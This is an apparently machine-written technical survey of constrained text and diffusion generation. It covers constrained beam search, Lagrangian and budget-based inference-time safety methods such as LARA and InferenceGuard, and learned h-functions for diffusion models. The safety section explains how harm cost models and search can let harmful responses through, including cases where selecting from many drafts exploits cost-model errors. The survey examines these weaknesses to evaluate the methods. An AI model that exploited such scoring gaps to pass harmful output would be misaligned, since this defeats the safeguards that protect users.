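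This comparison covers only 232 of the 500 tasks because the exact calculation didn't finish in time for the others. The untested tasks are probably those with the most complicated rules, for which an approximation is most useful.

More importantly, both numbers measure how well NFA-LM reproduces the HMM's probabilities, not how well the HMM approximates Gemma. Yidou-Weng and colleagues' result implies that the HMM's 128 hidden states can carry at most seven bits of information about the text so far. NFA-LM could therefore estimate the HMM's future validity almost perfectly and still be far from Gemma's conditional distribution. Researchers could measure that distance by comparing NFA-LM's outputs with those of rejection sampling, for rules that Gemma's outputs satisfy reasonably often without guidance.

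## Beam search with required words: what pruning discards

GeLaTo and LTLA found their CommonGen sentences with beam search, which looks for one highly probable text instead of drawing a text at random. At each step, the program extends every partial text it holds by every possible next token, ranks the results by probability, keeps the best few, and discards the rest. The number it keeps is called the beam width, and the discarding is called pruning.

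Beam search doesn't sample, so it offers no distribution guarantee. With the same model and prompt, it normally returns the same text every time. The tool described on Hugging Face's *constrained beam search* page requires users to turn random sampling off. Beam search also doesn't guarantee the most probable text, which is NP-hard to find in general. When the output must contain certain words, we can still evaluate a beam search by whether its output contains them and how much less probable that output is than the most probable valid one.

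### A rare word in a narrow beam

Suppose a model writes two-word captions, and the caption must contain "zebra". The first word is "horse" with probability 0.5, "cow" with 0.4 and "zebra" with 0.1. Six captions are possible:

| Caption | Probability |
|---|---|
| horse grazing | 0.30 |
| cow grazing | 0.24 |
| horse running | 0.20 |
| cow running | 0.16 |
| zebra grazing | 0.09 |
| zebra running | 0.01 |

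With a beam width of 2, the program keeps "horse" and "cow" after the first word and drops "zebra". It finishes with "horse grazing" and "cow grazing". Filtering these captions for "zebra" leaves none, and falling back on the highest-scoring one returns "horse grazing", which is invalid. Running the program again gives the same result, whereas rejection sampling would find a valid caption in ten draws on average.

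A slightly wider beam doesn't help. With a width of 3, "zebra" survives the first step, but "zebra grazing" ranks fifth at the second and drops out. The program needs a width of 5 to find one of the valid captions, even though there are only six captions in total.

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*, point out that filtering can require an infeasibly large beam if only improbable texts satisfy the rule. Such rules are common in translation, where a customer may insist on particular terms. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, picked random words from human translations of English sentences into German. Only about 18% of these words appeared in their system's unconstrained translations. A filter requiring just one such word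 would have rejected the system's translation more than four times in five.

### A separate beam for each set of words

Anderson and colleagues solve the problem by changing which partial texts compete. A finite automaton tracks which required words have appeared, and the program keeps a separate beam for each automaton state. In the zebra example, one beam holds captions that contain "zebra" and the other holds the rest. The partial caption "zebra" is the only candidate in its beam, so it survives pruning, and the program returns "zebra grazing".

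If a caption must contain both "chair" and "desk", the search keeps four beams, one for partial captions with neither word, one for each word alone, and one for both. Accepting "chairs" as an alternative to "chair" adds no beams, but each additional required word doubles the number, so k words need up to 2^k beams.

This was practical for captions because Anderson and colleagues required at most four words, which means 16 beams. Their program wrote 40,000 captions in well under an hour. The required words came from image labels and let the model describe objects that never appeared in its training captions. On ImageNet images, people judged 22% of the captions at least as good as a human-written one, up from 11%.

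The program stops when a finished, valid caption is more probable than every unfinished one it still holds. Adding words can't raise a caption's probability, so none of the unfinished captions could become more probable than the finished one. The program may still miss the most probable valid caption, because it may have pruned the beginning of that caption earlier.

In translation, the same search can satisfy the constraint without improving the text. Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints*, required the German word "Budget" to appear anywhere in the translation of a sentence that began "It already has the budget". The system had previously translated "budget" as "Haushalt". With the constraint, it wrote "Das Budget hat bereits den Haushalt", which contains the required word but translates "budget" twice.

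Their remedy uses attention, the weights that show which source words the model is drawing on at each step. The program inserts a required word only when the highest weight falls on the corresponding source word, then hides that source word from the model. With up to two required terms per sentence, this ran at 69% of the speed of unconstrained translation, compared with 20% for a beam per state. If the highest weight never falls on the right source word, the program cannot insert the term, so Hasler and colleagues fall back on the slower search. They report that this happens for fewer than 2% of inputs.

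### Counting the words

In *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, Hokamp and Liu (2017) reduce the number of beams by recording how many required tokens a partial text contains, not which ones. For ten required single-token words, they need 11 beams instead of 1,024.

The search still always produces a text with all the required words. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) explains why in terms of automata. Any partial text that lacks a required token can be extended with that token. The extended text moves to the next beam, where it competes only with texts that contain the same number of required tokens. If it is pruned, the texts that beat it have just as many, so the next beam always holds at least one text. After as many steps as there are required tokens, the last beam contains at least one text with all of them, even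 if it is only the required words in a row. More natural texts can replace it later.

This argument assumes that the model can always write the next required token, but other settings can prevent that. The example code in Hugging Face's *Guiding Text Generation with Constrained Beam Search in 🤗 Transformers* also forbids any token from appearing twice. If a user copies that setting and requires both "New York" and "New Jersey", the ban contradicts the requirement because it blocks the second "New". In the forum thread *Constrain output format from beam search in Donut doc classification*, a user with the same ban reported outputs that seemed to lack required pieces, although the thread's example doesn't establish the cause.

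A length limit can also make the required words impossible to include. Five required tokens and an end marker need six steps, so no valid text fits within a limit of five. With a longer limit, a text that postpones the required tokens for too long runs out of room for them. Hokamp and Liu's program stops filling the beams for such texts, which does no harm because other beams hold texts that have already placed more of the required tokens.

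The end marker is a greater risk. For each text, the program considers only the most probable ordinary continuations, up to the beam width, and it returns only texts that contain an end marker. If the end marker never ranks high enough, a text can contain every required word and still reach the limit unfinished. If this happened to every text, the program would have nothing to return. Reserving the last step for the end marker would prevent this, although the text might end abruptly.

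### Dividing a single beam

Grid beam search still needs more computation for each additional required token. Post and Vilar keep a single beam of fixed width and divide its places among groups of partial texts, according to how many required tokens they contain. At each step, the program considers three kinds of extension:

1. the most probable extensions overall, as in ordinary beam search;
2. every partial text extended by each required token it still lacks;
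3. every partial text extended by its own most probable next token.

It then fills each group's places with that group's most probable texts. If a group has too few texts, its spare places go to the nearest groups that have too many. It can add the end marker to a text only after the text contains every required token.

Hugging Face's guide illustrates a similar method with a beam width of 3 and the required phrase "is fast". After two steps, the program keeps "The is fast", "The dog is" and "The dog and". The first already contains the required phrase but makes no sense, while the other two could still lead to a better sentence. One step later, the program finds "The dog is fast".

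With a beam width of 10, Post and Vilar's program took about 0.6 seconds per sentence however many tokens they required, roughly three times as long as unconstrained translation. With a width of 5, it still included every required word, but the translations were worse. When it had to include four random words from the human translation, its translations scored lower than those without any required words. One possible reason is how the program allocates places in the beam. If there are more required tokens than places, it gives every place to texts that contain all the required tokens or, until such texts exist, to those that contain the most. The program therefore favors texts that insert the required words as early as possible.

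### Pruning by score

Post and Vilar also discard any partial text whose log probability falls below that of the best finished text by more than a set amount, which they call the pruning threshold. Without this pruning, their program took nearly twice as long because it kept extending poor texts to the maximum length after finding good ones.

They tested several thresholds with words taken from the human translation. These are the BLEU scores, measured against that translation:

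| Required words | No threshold | 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 24.5 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| Two | 26.0 | 25.3 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| Four | 26.2 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 26.9 |

The threshold made almost no difference to ordinary translation. But when the program had to include four correct words, a threshold of 3 lowered the score to 23.7, below the score with no required words.

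Even the strictest threshold can't remove the last valid text here, because the program measures the gap from a finished text, and only texts with all the required words can finish. A program that measured the gap from the best unfinished text could remove every valid text. Suppose the model gives a required word a probability of 0.001 at a point where the most likely word has 0.5. Choosing the required word puts a text behind by log(500), or 6.2, so a threshold of 3 or 5 would remove it immediately. If this happened to every text that used the required word, the search would end with fluent sentences that lack it.

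### Dropping texts that can't finish in time

*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton to decide which texts to discard. It accepts rules about order as well as presence, such as a requirement that "dog" come before "frisbee". As in globally constrained decoding, the program removes any text that can't reach acceptance in the steps left. It checks this by calculating each state's distance, the smallest number of tokens needed to reach acceptance.

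The proof that every output is valid works step by step. If a text's distance is no greater than the number of steps left, some token reduces the distance by one, so at least one extension also passes the test. When no steps are left, every surviving text has distance zero, so the automaton accepts it.

With this test alone, a beam could fill with texts that leave all the required words until the deadline. Collura and colleagues therefore raise the scores of tokens that bring a text closer to acceptance, and by more as the deadline approaches. At the end, they rank the surviving texts by the model's original probabilities. They don't claim that the search finds the most probable valid text.

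The proof doesn't quite match the published pseudocode when a word consists of several tokens. In the paper's example, the text must contain "cat" and "politician", and "politician" takes three tokens. Suppose "cat" has appeared and four steps remain, exactly enough for "politician" and the end marker. Writing the first token of "politician" leaves three steps, but the automaton reads whole words, so it still gives the distance as four. The program therefore blocks that token, along with every other token, and no valid extension is left. An automaton that read tokens instead of words would avoid this problem.

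The problem didn't appear in the experiments, perhaps because the higher scores usually get the words included well before the deadline. On CommonGen with GPT-2 Large, every sentence contained all the required concepts. With 64 beams, the program took 4.4 seconds per sentence, compared with 8.1 for Ctrl-G. Its BLEU score was 47.9, compared with Ctrl-G's 32.1. But it scored slightly lower than Ctrl-G on two other measures of similarity to human-written sentences, so the difference in BLEU probably exaggerates any difference in quality.

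When the task also fixed the order of the concepts, Llama 8B with this method followed the rule every time. OpenAI's GPT-4 followed it 83.3% of the time from a prompt alone, and its reasoning model o1 did so 99.8% of the time.

### Valid sentences that the search can't reach

Pruning can remove every text that could satisfy the rule, as in the zebra example, and anyone who looks for "zebra" in the output will notice. Grid beam search always keeps a text that can satisfy the rule, but it may discard the beginnings of better ones. Checking the output for the required words won't reveal this, because they are all there.

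Papay and Klinger show that grid beam search does this systematically, because texts with common required words compete against texts with rare ones. Suppose a sentence must contain "dog" and "accordion", and each beam has room for one text. Two partial texts each contain one of the words:

| Word already included | Probability so far | Probability of adding the other word next | Probability with both words |
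|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |
| accordion | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |

Each text contains one required word, so both belong in the same beam. The program keeps the one with "dog", which is 40 times as probable so far. But the text with "accordion" already contains the difficult word, and would have been 2.5 times as probable as the other once each contained both words. With a separate beam for each automaton state, the two texts would not compete for the same place.

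Papay and Klinger's fair grid beam search keeps the same number of beams but takes the missing words into account. For single-token words, it ranks each text by

log P(text so far) + sum of log(average probability of each missing word)

The program averages each word's next-token probabilities over the texts it generated earlier. Suppose the averages are 0.005 for "dog" and 0.00005 for "accordion". The text with "dog" then scores log(0.02 × 0.00005) = log(0.000001), and the text with "accordion" scores log(0.0005 × 0.005) = log(0.0000025), so the program now keeps the text with "accordion". The second term is a crude substitute for future validity because it ignores the context in which the missing words will appear.

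Doing the calculation for every set of missing words takes time that grows exponentially with the number of required words. It doesn't run the language model, though, and took less than a second per text in the experiments.

The first experiment used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Papay and Klinger drew 1,000 random sets of five words from the 5,000 most frequent in a large collection of American English. The prompt asked for a one-sentence story and didn't mention the words. They measured the rank correlation between a word's frequency and its position among the five. A negative value means common words tended to come first. For five single-token words, keeping one beam per state requires 32 beams, while a grid requires six.

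| Method | Rank correlation | Average negative log-probability | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam per state | 0.018 (not significant) | 58.40 | 47 s |
| Grid | −0.100 | 60.81 | 21 s |
| Fair grid | 0.027 (not significant) | 60.48 | 22 s |

The grid's tendency to put common words first was weak but statistically clear, and the fair version removed it. The sentences found with one beam per state had an average log-probability 2.41 higher than the grid's, so they were typically about 11 times as probable. The fair version closed only about a seventh of this gap. Some of the rest probably comes from the one-beam-per-state search keeping more than five times as many beams. The experiment didn't include a grid with wider beams, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

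The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and related concepts from CommonGen, again without naming them in the prompt. The correlation was −0.28 for the ordinary grid and −0.06 for the fair version, whose sentences were typically at least 2.7 times as probable. Both took about three and a half minutes per sentence. The automata were too large for Papay and Klinger to run a beam per state, so it is unclear whether the remaining −0.06 comes from bias or from the natural order of the words.

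In preliminary tests, the fair version performed erratically when the prompt named the concepts, because naming them changed the words' average probabilities. This limits its use for now, since most people who require certain words would also mention them in the prompt.

People didn't rate the sentences in either experiment, and a more probable sentence isn't always a better one. Post and Vilar found that requiring words from the human translation lowered the probability of their system's output but raised its BLEU score. Requiring an unsuitable word, however, can badly distort a sentence. When they required "weak" in a sentence about a senior figure from Berlin, the system wrote "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin."

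Repeating a beam search prunes the same beginnings every time, so it won't reveal what was discarded. Separate runs of a particle method can recover different drafts, because chance affects which ones survive. With beam search, a developer can rerun a sample of tasks with a wider beam, or with one beam per state if there are only a few required words. If the new outputs are much more probable, the original search was pruning the beginnings of better sentences.

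## A safety limit that is meant to hold almost surely

A program can check whether a text contains "zebra" by searching for the word, but no such test exists for whether a response is harmful. Developers therefore train a cost model, a neural network that assigns each response a number, with higher numbers for more harm. The training data are pairs of responses in which people have marked the more harmful one. The safety rule then becomes a limit on the number the model assigns.

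The limit can apply to the average response or to every response. Suppose 99 of a model's 100 responses have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 10. The average is 0.1, which satisfies an average limit of 1, but one response breaks a per-response limit of 1. If costs can't be negative, an average of 0.1 still means that at most 10% of the responses have a cost of 1 or more. But cost models often give harmless responses negative scores. If the other 99 responses each scored −4, the average would be −3.86, which wouldn't reveal the response that scored 10.

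A limit of zero on average cost is a special case, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if all of them are zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use this fact to train simulated robots that must never hit a hazard or exceed a speed limit. They prove that an idealized version of their method reaches zero cost in any finite environment where that is possible. The practical version uses estimates from sampled runs, and its robots completed 66% to 100% of runs without a violation, depending on the task. Neither this method nor the ten others they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

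### One multiplier for all responses

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies an average limit during training. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then fine-tunes the language model to be as helpful as possible, less a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, while keeping the average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, pursue the same goal without changing the language model. Their method, LARA, scores each response by

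helpfulness − λ × cost

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily harm is penalized. For a fixed λ, the best distribution is the base model reweighted by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Raising λ never raises the average harm under this distribution, so a program can find the right value by binary search, estimating the average harm at each value it tries.

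Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 base-model responses each, and take a value near the top of the plausible range to be cautious. For each new prompt, the program draws 20 responses and returns the one with the highest score. They tried several limits with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
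| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None is high enough | – |

The program met every achievable limit. These measurements are better evidence than the theory, because the formula describes the reweighted distribution, and picking the best of 20 responses produces a somewhat different distribution. The theorem on the accuracy of the estimated multiplier is also too loose to help here. It applies only if its error term is below 0.5, but with 20 responses per prompt that term would exceed 300, even if helpfulness and cost ranged only from −1 to 1 and β and the largest permitted multiplier were both 1.

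Chittepu and colleagues then had separate helpfulness and cost models rate the responses to 1,024 test prompts. With a multiplier of 0.6, LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the language model unchanged, although Safe RLHF did better. Raising the multiplier to 2 made LARA's responses slightly less harmful but also less helpful. Without a multiplier, the responses were highly harmful.

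When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the responses instead, the multiplier made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other models, so Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it was judging overall quality. They may be right, but the result would look the same if the multiplier mainly changed the cost models' scores and had little effect on harm that a different judge could recognize.

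LARA has no limit for individual responses, so if all 20 drafts are harmful, it still returns one of them. Its limit applies to the average across all prompts, so very harmless answers about cooking can offset harmful ones about weapons. Chittepu and colleagues call this a soft constraint and acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures.

### Tracking the remaining budget

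A multiplier is also a poor way to enforce a limit on each response. Suppose the limit is 10 and a program has three drafts to choose from:

| Draft | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 1 |

B is the most helpful draft within the limit, but no value of the multiplier λ makes the program pick it. The program picks A, which is over the limit, when λ is below 0.6, and C when λ is above 0.6.

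Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, replace the multiplier with a budget. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a budget z and updates it after every token:

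new z = (old z − cost of the token) / γ

The discount factor γ, 0.999 in the experiments, gives later costs slightly less weight. Without discounting, a response that starts with a budget of 10 and incurs costs of 3 and 4 has 3 left. A further cost of 5 takes the budget to −2.

The next choice depends on a state that includes the remaining budget, much as it depends on an automaton's state under a grammar. The goal is then to find the policy, or rule for choosing tokens, with the lowest average total cost. The cost of a response is its shortfall in helpfulness if it stays within its budget, and infinite if it uses the budget up.

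If a policy had any positive probability p of exceeding the budget, its average cost would include the term p × ∞ and so be infinite. A policy with a finite average cost therefore exceeds the budget with probability zero.

In other words, the policy stays within the budget almost surely, which means with probability exactly one. The abstract explains the term as "with a probability approaching one", which is weaker. A program that compares N drafts and fails once in every N prompts has a success probability that approaches one as N grows, but it still fails at every N. The proof supports the stronger claim, under these assumptions:

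- An optimal policy exists and has a finite average cost. This requires a response within the budget for essentially every prompt.
- Token costs are never negative, so a response can't earn back budget it has spent.
- The language model's internal state, together with the remaining budget, determines the costs and what can happen next.
- The cost that measures unhelpfulness is bounded and never negative, and the costs and transitions meet certain continuity conditions.

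Assuming that the average cost is finite already rules out violations. An ordinary language model doesn't satisfy this assumption because it gives every token some probability, so its average cost is infinite if even one possible response exceeds the budget. The hard part is finding a policy that does satisfy it, since an exact search would have to consider every possible continuation.

### Where the program departs from the proof

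InferenceGuard replaces infinity with a large finite number, n. If n is large enough, an optimal policy will still never choose a response over the budget when one within it exists. This is because the program chooses every token and its objective, unlike the one in KL-penalized training, has no KL term that favors keeping invalid outputs possible. The finite number makes a difference when the search finds only responses over the budget, because the program can still rank them and return one.

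The output can exceed the safety budget because the program uses a limited search instead of the optimal policy. In the main experiments, the program generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter, and repeats this up to a length of 128 tokens. If every continuation appears to exceed the budget, it tries once more, avoiding tokens it has already tried at the same positions. If that fails too, it proceeds with the continuations it has. At the end, it returns the best candidate even if all of them are over the budget. The published algorithm has no step that reports this to the user.

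As with required words, pruning can remove the beginnings of the only safe responses. To choose which partial responses to keep, the program can use a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters trained on five base-model responses to each training prompt. The critic estimates a partial response's future validity, which under this rule is the probability that it will end within the budget. The program penalizes any partial response whose estimate is 0.5 or lower, so it treats a 45% chance of a safe ending as no chance, even though a careful search might have found that ending.

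The cost model also breaks the assumption that costs are never negative. The average costs that Ji and colleagues report are mostly negative, so the model evidently gives some text a negative cost. A response could then get a cost of 15 from a harmful passage and −8 from harmless text, and count as safe with a total of 7.

### Safety rates of 91% and 100%

Ji and colleagues tested two language models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard safety dataset. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, whereas Beaver-7B-v3 did. The budget was 10. The table gives the share of responses within the budget and their average helpfulness score:

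| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: helpfulness | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best of 200, multiplier | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best of 200, budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, multiplier | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
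| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

The budget did better than the multiplier on both measures in every comparison. The multiplier was 5 in these tests, and Ji and colleagues didn't calibrate it as LARA does. Better calibration might have helped, but when they raised the multiplier to 10 for the best of 500 Alpaca responses, the share within the budget rose only from 52.2% to 54.0%.

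Most of InferenceGuard's advantage over beam search with a budget probably comes from its second attempts. On Alpaca, InferenceGuard without its critic kept 29 percentage points more responses within the budget than beam search did, and the critic added another three. More computation alone doesn't explain this, because beam search with twice as many candidates took longer than InferenceGuard and kept only 61.8% of responses within the budget. However, the full method takes 71 seconds per Alpaca response, compared with 1.1 for the base model.

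Ranking the methods by average cost would have given a different order. On Beaver, beam search with a multiplier had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard with the critic (−4.21 compared with −2.94), but about one in eight of its responses exceeded the budget. However, the average cost and the over-budget rate may be based on different scales. Alpaca's base responses had an average cost of 1.33, yet 70.5% of them exceeded 10. If both figures used the same scale, the remaining responses would have to average below −19.

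The program doesn't achieve what the theorem describes, since about 9% of its responses on Alpaca exceeded the budget. An optimal policy should have kept close to 100% of responses within the budget, because a short refusal would presumably have met it on almost any prompt.

The Beaver result is consistent with the theorem but can't establish a probability of one. If Ji and colleagues used all 3,400 prompts in the test set and found no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 880 violations per million responses, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

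The theorem is still useful for improving the program. If a prompt has a safe response, an optimal policy would never exceed the budget. Any violation on such a prompt must therefore come from the search, the critic or a departure from the assumptions, and developers can test these separately.

### When the cost model is wrong

A final check that replaces any finished response that exceeds the budget with a fixed refusal would prevent over-budget responses from reaching the user. *Safety Game* (2025), which chooses among several candidate answers under a safety limit for each prompt, similarly returns a safe baseline answer when necessary. With this check, InferenceGuard would have a validity guarantee even if the critic and search performed badly, provided the refusal itself was within the budget.

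The guarantee would apply to the cost model's score, which is only a proxy for harm. In the InferenceGuard experiments, the same cost model guided the search and graded the results. This setup allows a fair comparison of how well each method controls the score, but it can't detect harmful responses that the cost model misses.

Searching through many drafts makes such mistakes more likely to affect the final answer. Suppose that 98% of a base model's responses to a dangerous question are harmful, and the cost model passes all the harmless responses but also wrongly passes about one in 50 of the harmful ones. Then about 4% of drafts pass, and half of those are harmful. A program that draws 10 drafts, returns a random one that passes, and refuses if none do would give a harmful answer about 17% of the time. With 128 drafts, it would almost always find one that passes, and would give a harmful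 answer about 50% of the time. Choosing the most helpful passing draft instead could raise that figure, because the harmful drafts may be the ones that answer the question.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that when the reward and cost models contain errors, choosing the best of N responses may not yield the optimal one, even as N grows without limit. To measure how often this happens, developers need ratings from people, or at least from a cost model that wasn't used in the search.

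## Images and molecules from diffusion models: guidance, projection and conditioning

An image is a list of pixel values, and a molecule's shape is a list of atom positions. Models that generate such lists usually start from random noise and turn it into a sample through many small steps. Diffusion models are trained to remove noise that has been added to training examples, and many add a little fresh noise at each step of generation. Flow models learn a velocity for every point and time, then follow it without adding noise. Either way, each step changes the whole image or molecule, so there is no next token to mask.

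Developers impose rules on these models in three ways:

- Guidance adds the gradient of a reward or penalty to each step, which pushes the sample in the direction that improves the score fastest.
- Projection moves the sample to the nearest point that obeys the rule.
- Conditioning changes the drift, the average movement at each step, so that the finished samples follow the conditional distribution.

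### A normal variable that must be at least 2

Suppose a model generates a number from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the number must be at least 2. The constraint mass Z is 0.023, so rejection sampling needs 44 draws on average to get one valid number.

A pass/fail score is flat except at 2, so guidance needs a smoother score. The simplest is a linear reward, which reweights the bell curve by exp(a × x), moving its mean to a and keeping its shape. To put 99.9% of samples above 2, the mean has to be 3.09 standard deviations above 2, at about 5.1. Half the samples then exceed 5.1, compared with only about eight in a million under the conditional distribution.

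A penalty that applies only below 2 would cause less distortion, because it doesn't change the relative probabilities of valid numbers. But if the penalty is k × (2 − x)², k has to be about 4.4 million to make 99.9% of samples valid. The gradient at x = 1 then has a magnitude of about 8.8 million, and a sampler with ordinary step sizes would overshoot far.

Projecting the finished samples moves every number below 2 to exactly 2. Then 97.7% of the output equals 2, and only the other 2.3% follows the conditional distribution.

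| Method | Valid samples | Mean | Total variation distance from the conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.3% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Guidance with a linear reward | 99.9% | 5.09 | 0.94 |
| Projection of finished samples | 100% | 2.01 | 0.98 |
| Conditioning | 100% | 2.37 | 0 |

By this measure, projection leaves the samples as far from the conditional distribution as no steering at all, even though every sample is valid.

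### The drift that gives the conditional distribution

Conditioning uses future validity, as exact conditioning of text does. Here it depends on the time t and the current value x, so we write it as h(t, x). Suppose the base model's small steps follow

dY = f(t, Y) dt + g(t) dB

where f is the drift, dB is random noise and g(t) sets its size. The conditioned process is then

dY = [f(t, Y) + g(t)² × ∇log h(t, Y)] dt + g(t) dB

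The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. In *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) prove that this process ends in a sample from exactly the conditional distribution if Z is above zero and the starting noise is also reweighted by h.

In the normal example, there is a formula for h. These are its values at the point where half the variance comes from the finished number and half from noise:

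| Current value | Future validity h | Push, ∇log h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

The push is strongest on samples that are likely to fail. Near the end of sampling, it grows without limit on any number still below 2. When noise makes up one ten-thousandth of the variance, the push on a number at 1.9 is about 1,000.

### Learning the drift from the model's own samples

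For images and molecules, there is no formula for h, so a program has to estimate it. Guo and colleagues run the base model many times without steering it and label each run 1 if the finished sample is valid and 0 if it isn't. They then train a network to predict the label from the sample's state at every earlier time. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is h.

The drift depends on the slope of h, but a network can estimate h well and still get its slope wrong. For example, an error of 0.001 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. Guo and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the slope. Over a short time δ, they multiply the change in the first network's estimate of h by the change in the sample, then divide by g² × δ. The average of this quantity is approximately the slope.

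Their first error bound concerns the learned drift. If the estimate of ∇log h is never off by more than η, the total variation distance from the base model's conditional distribution is at most

η × (largest value of g) × √T / 2

where T is the length of the process. With T and the largest g both equal to 1, an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.05. No more than 5% of samples could then be invalid, since the conditional distribution never produces an invalid one.

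The second bound concerns the base model's own errors. If the base model is a distance d from the distribution of real data, their conditional distributions are at most 3d/(2Z) apart, where Z is now the probability that real data obey the rule. In the normal example, this bound is 66d. The actual error can grow 44-fold. If a base model misplaces one percentage point of probability within the region above 2, its distance from the real distribution is 0.01 before conditioning and 0.44 after.

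Guo and colleagues also bound the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This bound doesn't contain 1/Z, and they describe it as more suitable for rare events. But its proof also assumes a limit on the average of h^(−3/2), which is about 290 at the noisy start of the normal example. The theorem doesn't cover this example anyway, because it assumes that h falls in every direction at least as fast as a bell curve, and here h levels off at 1 for large numbers.

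### Whether a learned drift still gives probability one

Whether every sample is valid depends on how the learned drift behaves near the end of the process. By Girsanov's theorem, which Guo and colleagues use in their proofs, a bounded change in the drift can't change which events are possible. So if the learned drift stayed within a fixed distance of the exact one right up to the end, every sample would still be valid.

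The exact push grows without limit on samples that are still invalid, but implementations normally keep the learned push bounded, for instance by adding a small constant to h before dividing by it. The guided process then differs from the base model only by a bounded change in drift, and because the base model can produce invalid samples, the guided one can too. With finite steps, noise in the last step can also carry a valid sample back across the boundary.

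In their first experiment, Guo and colleagues generated numbers from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, restricted to values above 3. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the samples and the target was 0.069 with one network and 0.044 with two. They call this a close match, but it isn't exact. In statistical tests, the probability of gaps that large arising by chance was below one in 10⁴⁹.

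In a financial test, the model generated 64-day histories for four stocks, with the condition that Tesla's cumulative log return over the last ten days be below −5%. When Guo and colleagues kept only the base model's histories that met this condition, a portfolio split equally among the stocks lost an average of 2.21% over the last five days. In theory, the learned push should have strength 1, but at that strength the average loss was only 0.01% with one network and 0.36% with two. Raising the strength to 5 and 2, respectively, brought the losses to 1.34% and 1.13%.

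Another test used an exponential distribution with mean 1 and required samples to exceed 1. The base model breaks this rule 63% of the time, and about 9% of the guided samples still broke it. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a developer can adjust the guidance strength to get softer and more realistic samples, but it also means that the method doesn't guarantee that samples obey the rule. In their simulation of a hospital in flu season, queues grew more slowly with guided samples than with samples that all obeyed the rules, so a planner who assumed that every guided sample obeyed them would underestimate the queues.

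### Learning from pass/fail labels

Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, avoid running the base model during training. They label real examples as valid or invalid, add noise to them, and train a small network to predict the label from the noisy version. The network estimates the chance that a perfect model of the data would turn a noisy sample into a valid one, which can differ from the base model's chance of doing so. Their image model produced images with enough red pixels 31.5% of the time with 1,000 steps and 46.0% of the time with 100. With 100 steps, the network's average calibration error was 0.155 on the model's own samples and 0.049 on noisy real images.

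The main experiment concerns the size of the push. Some guidance methods rescale it to the same length for every sample. In the normal example, a number at 4 would then get the same push as a number at 0, although the 4 will probably end up valid without it and the 0 almost certainly won't.

Jaiswal and Farooque measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept the direction of each push and the average size at each step the same, and changed only how the total was divided among samples. The ranges cover three separately trained networks, and the guidance strength was 2:

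| Rule | No guidance | Normal pushes | Equal pushes | Pushes proportional to 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough red pixels | 31.3% | 98.2–99.0% | 79.7–80.8% | 86.2–89.0% |
| Bright upper half | 23.1% | 98.5–99.7% | 81.2–82.7% | 91.6–94.5% |

Equal pushes reduced the share of valid images by 17.0 to 18.5 points, while image quality stayed about the same. Making the pushes proportional to 1/h recovered part of the loss. Equal pushes also did worse in all 26 further configurations, by 1.1 to 22.4 points.

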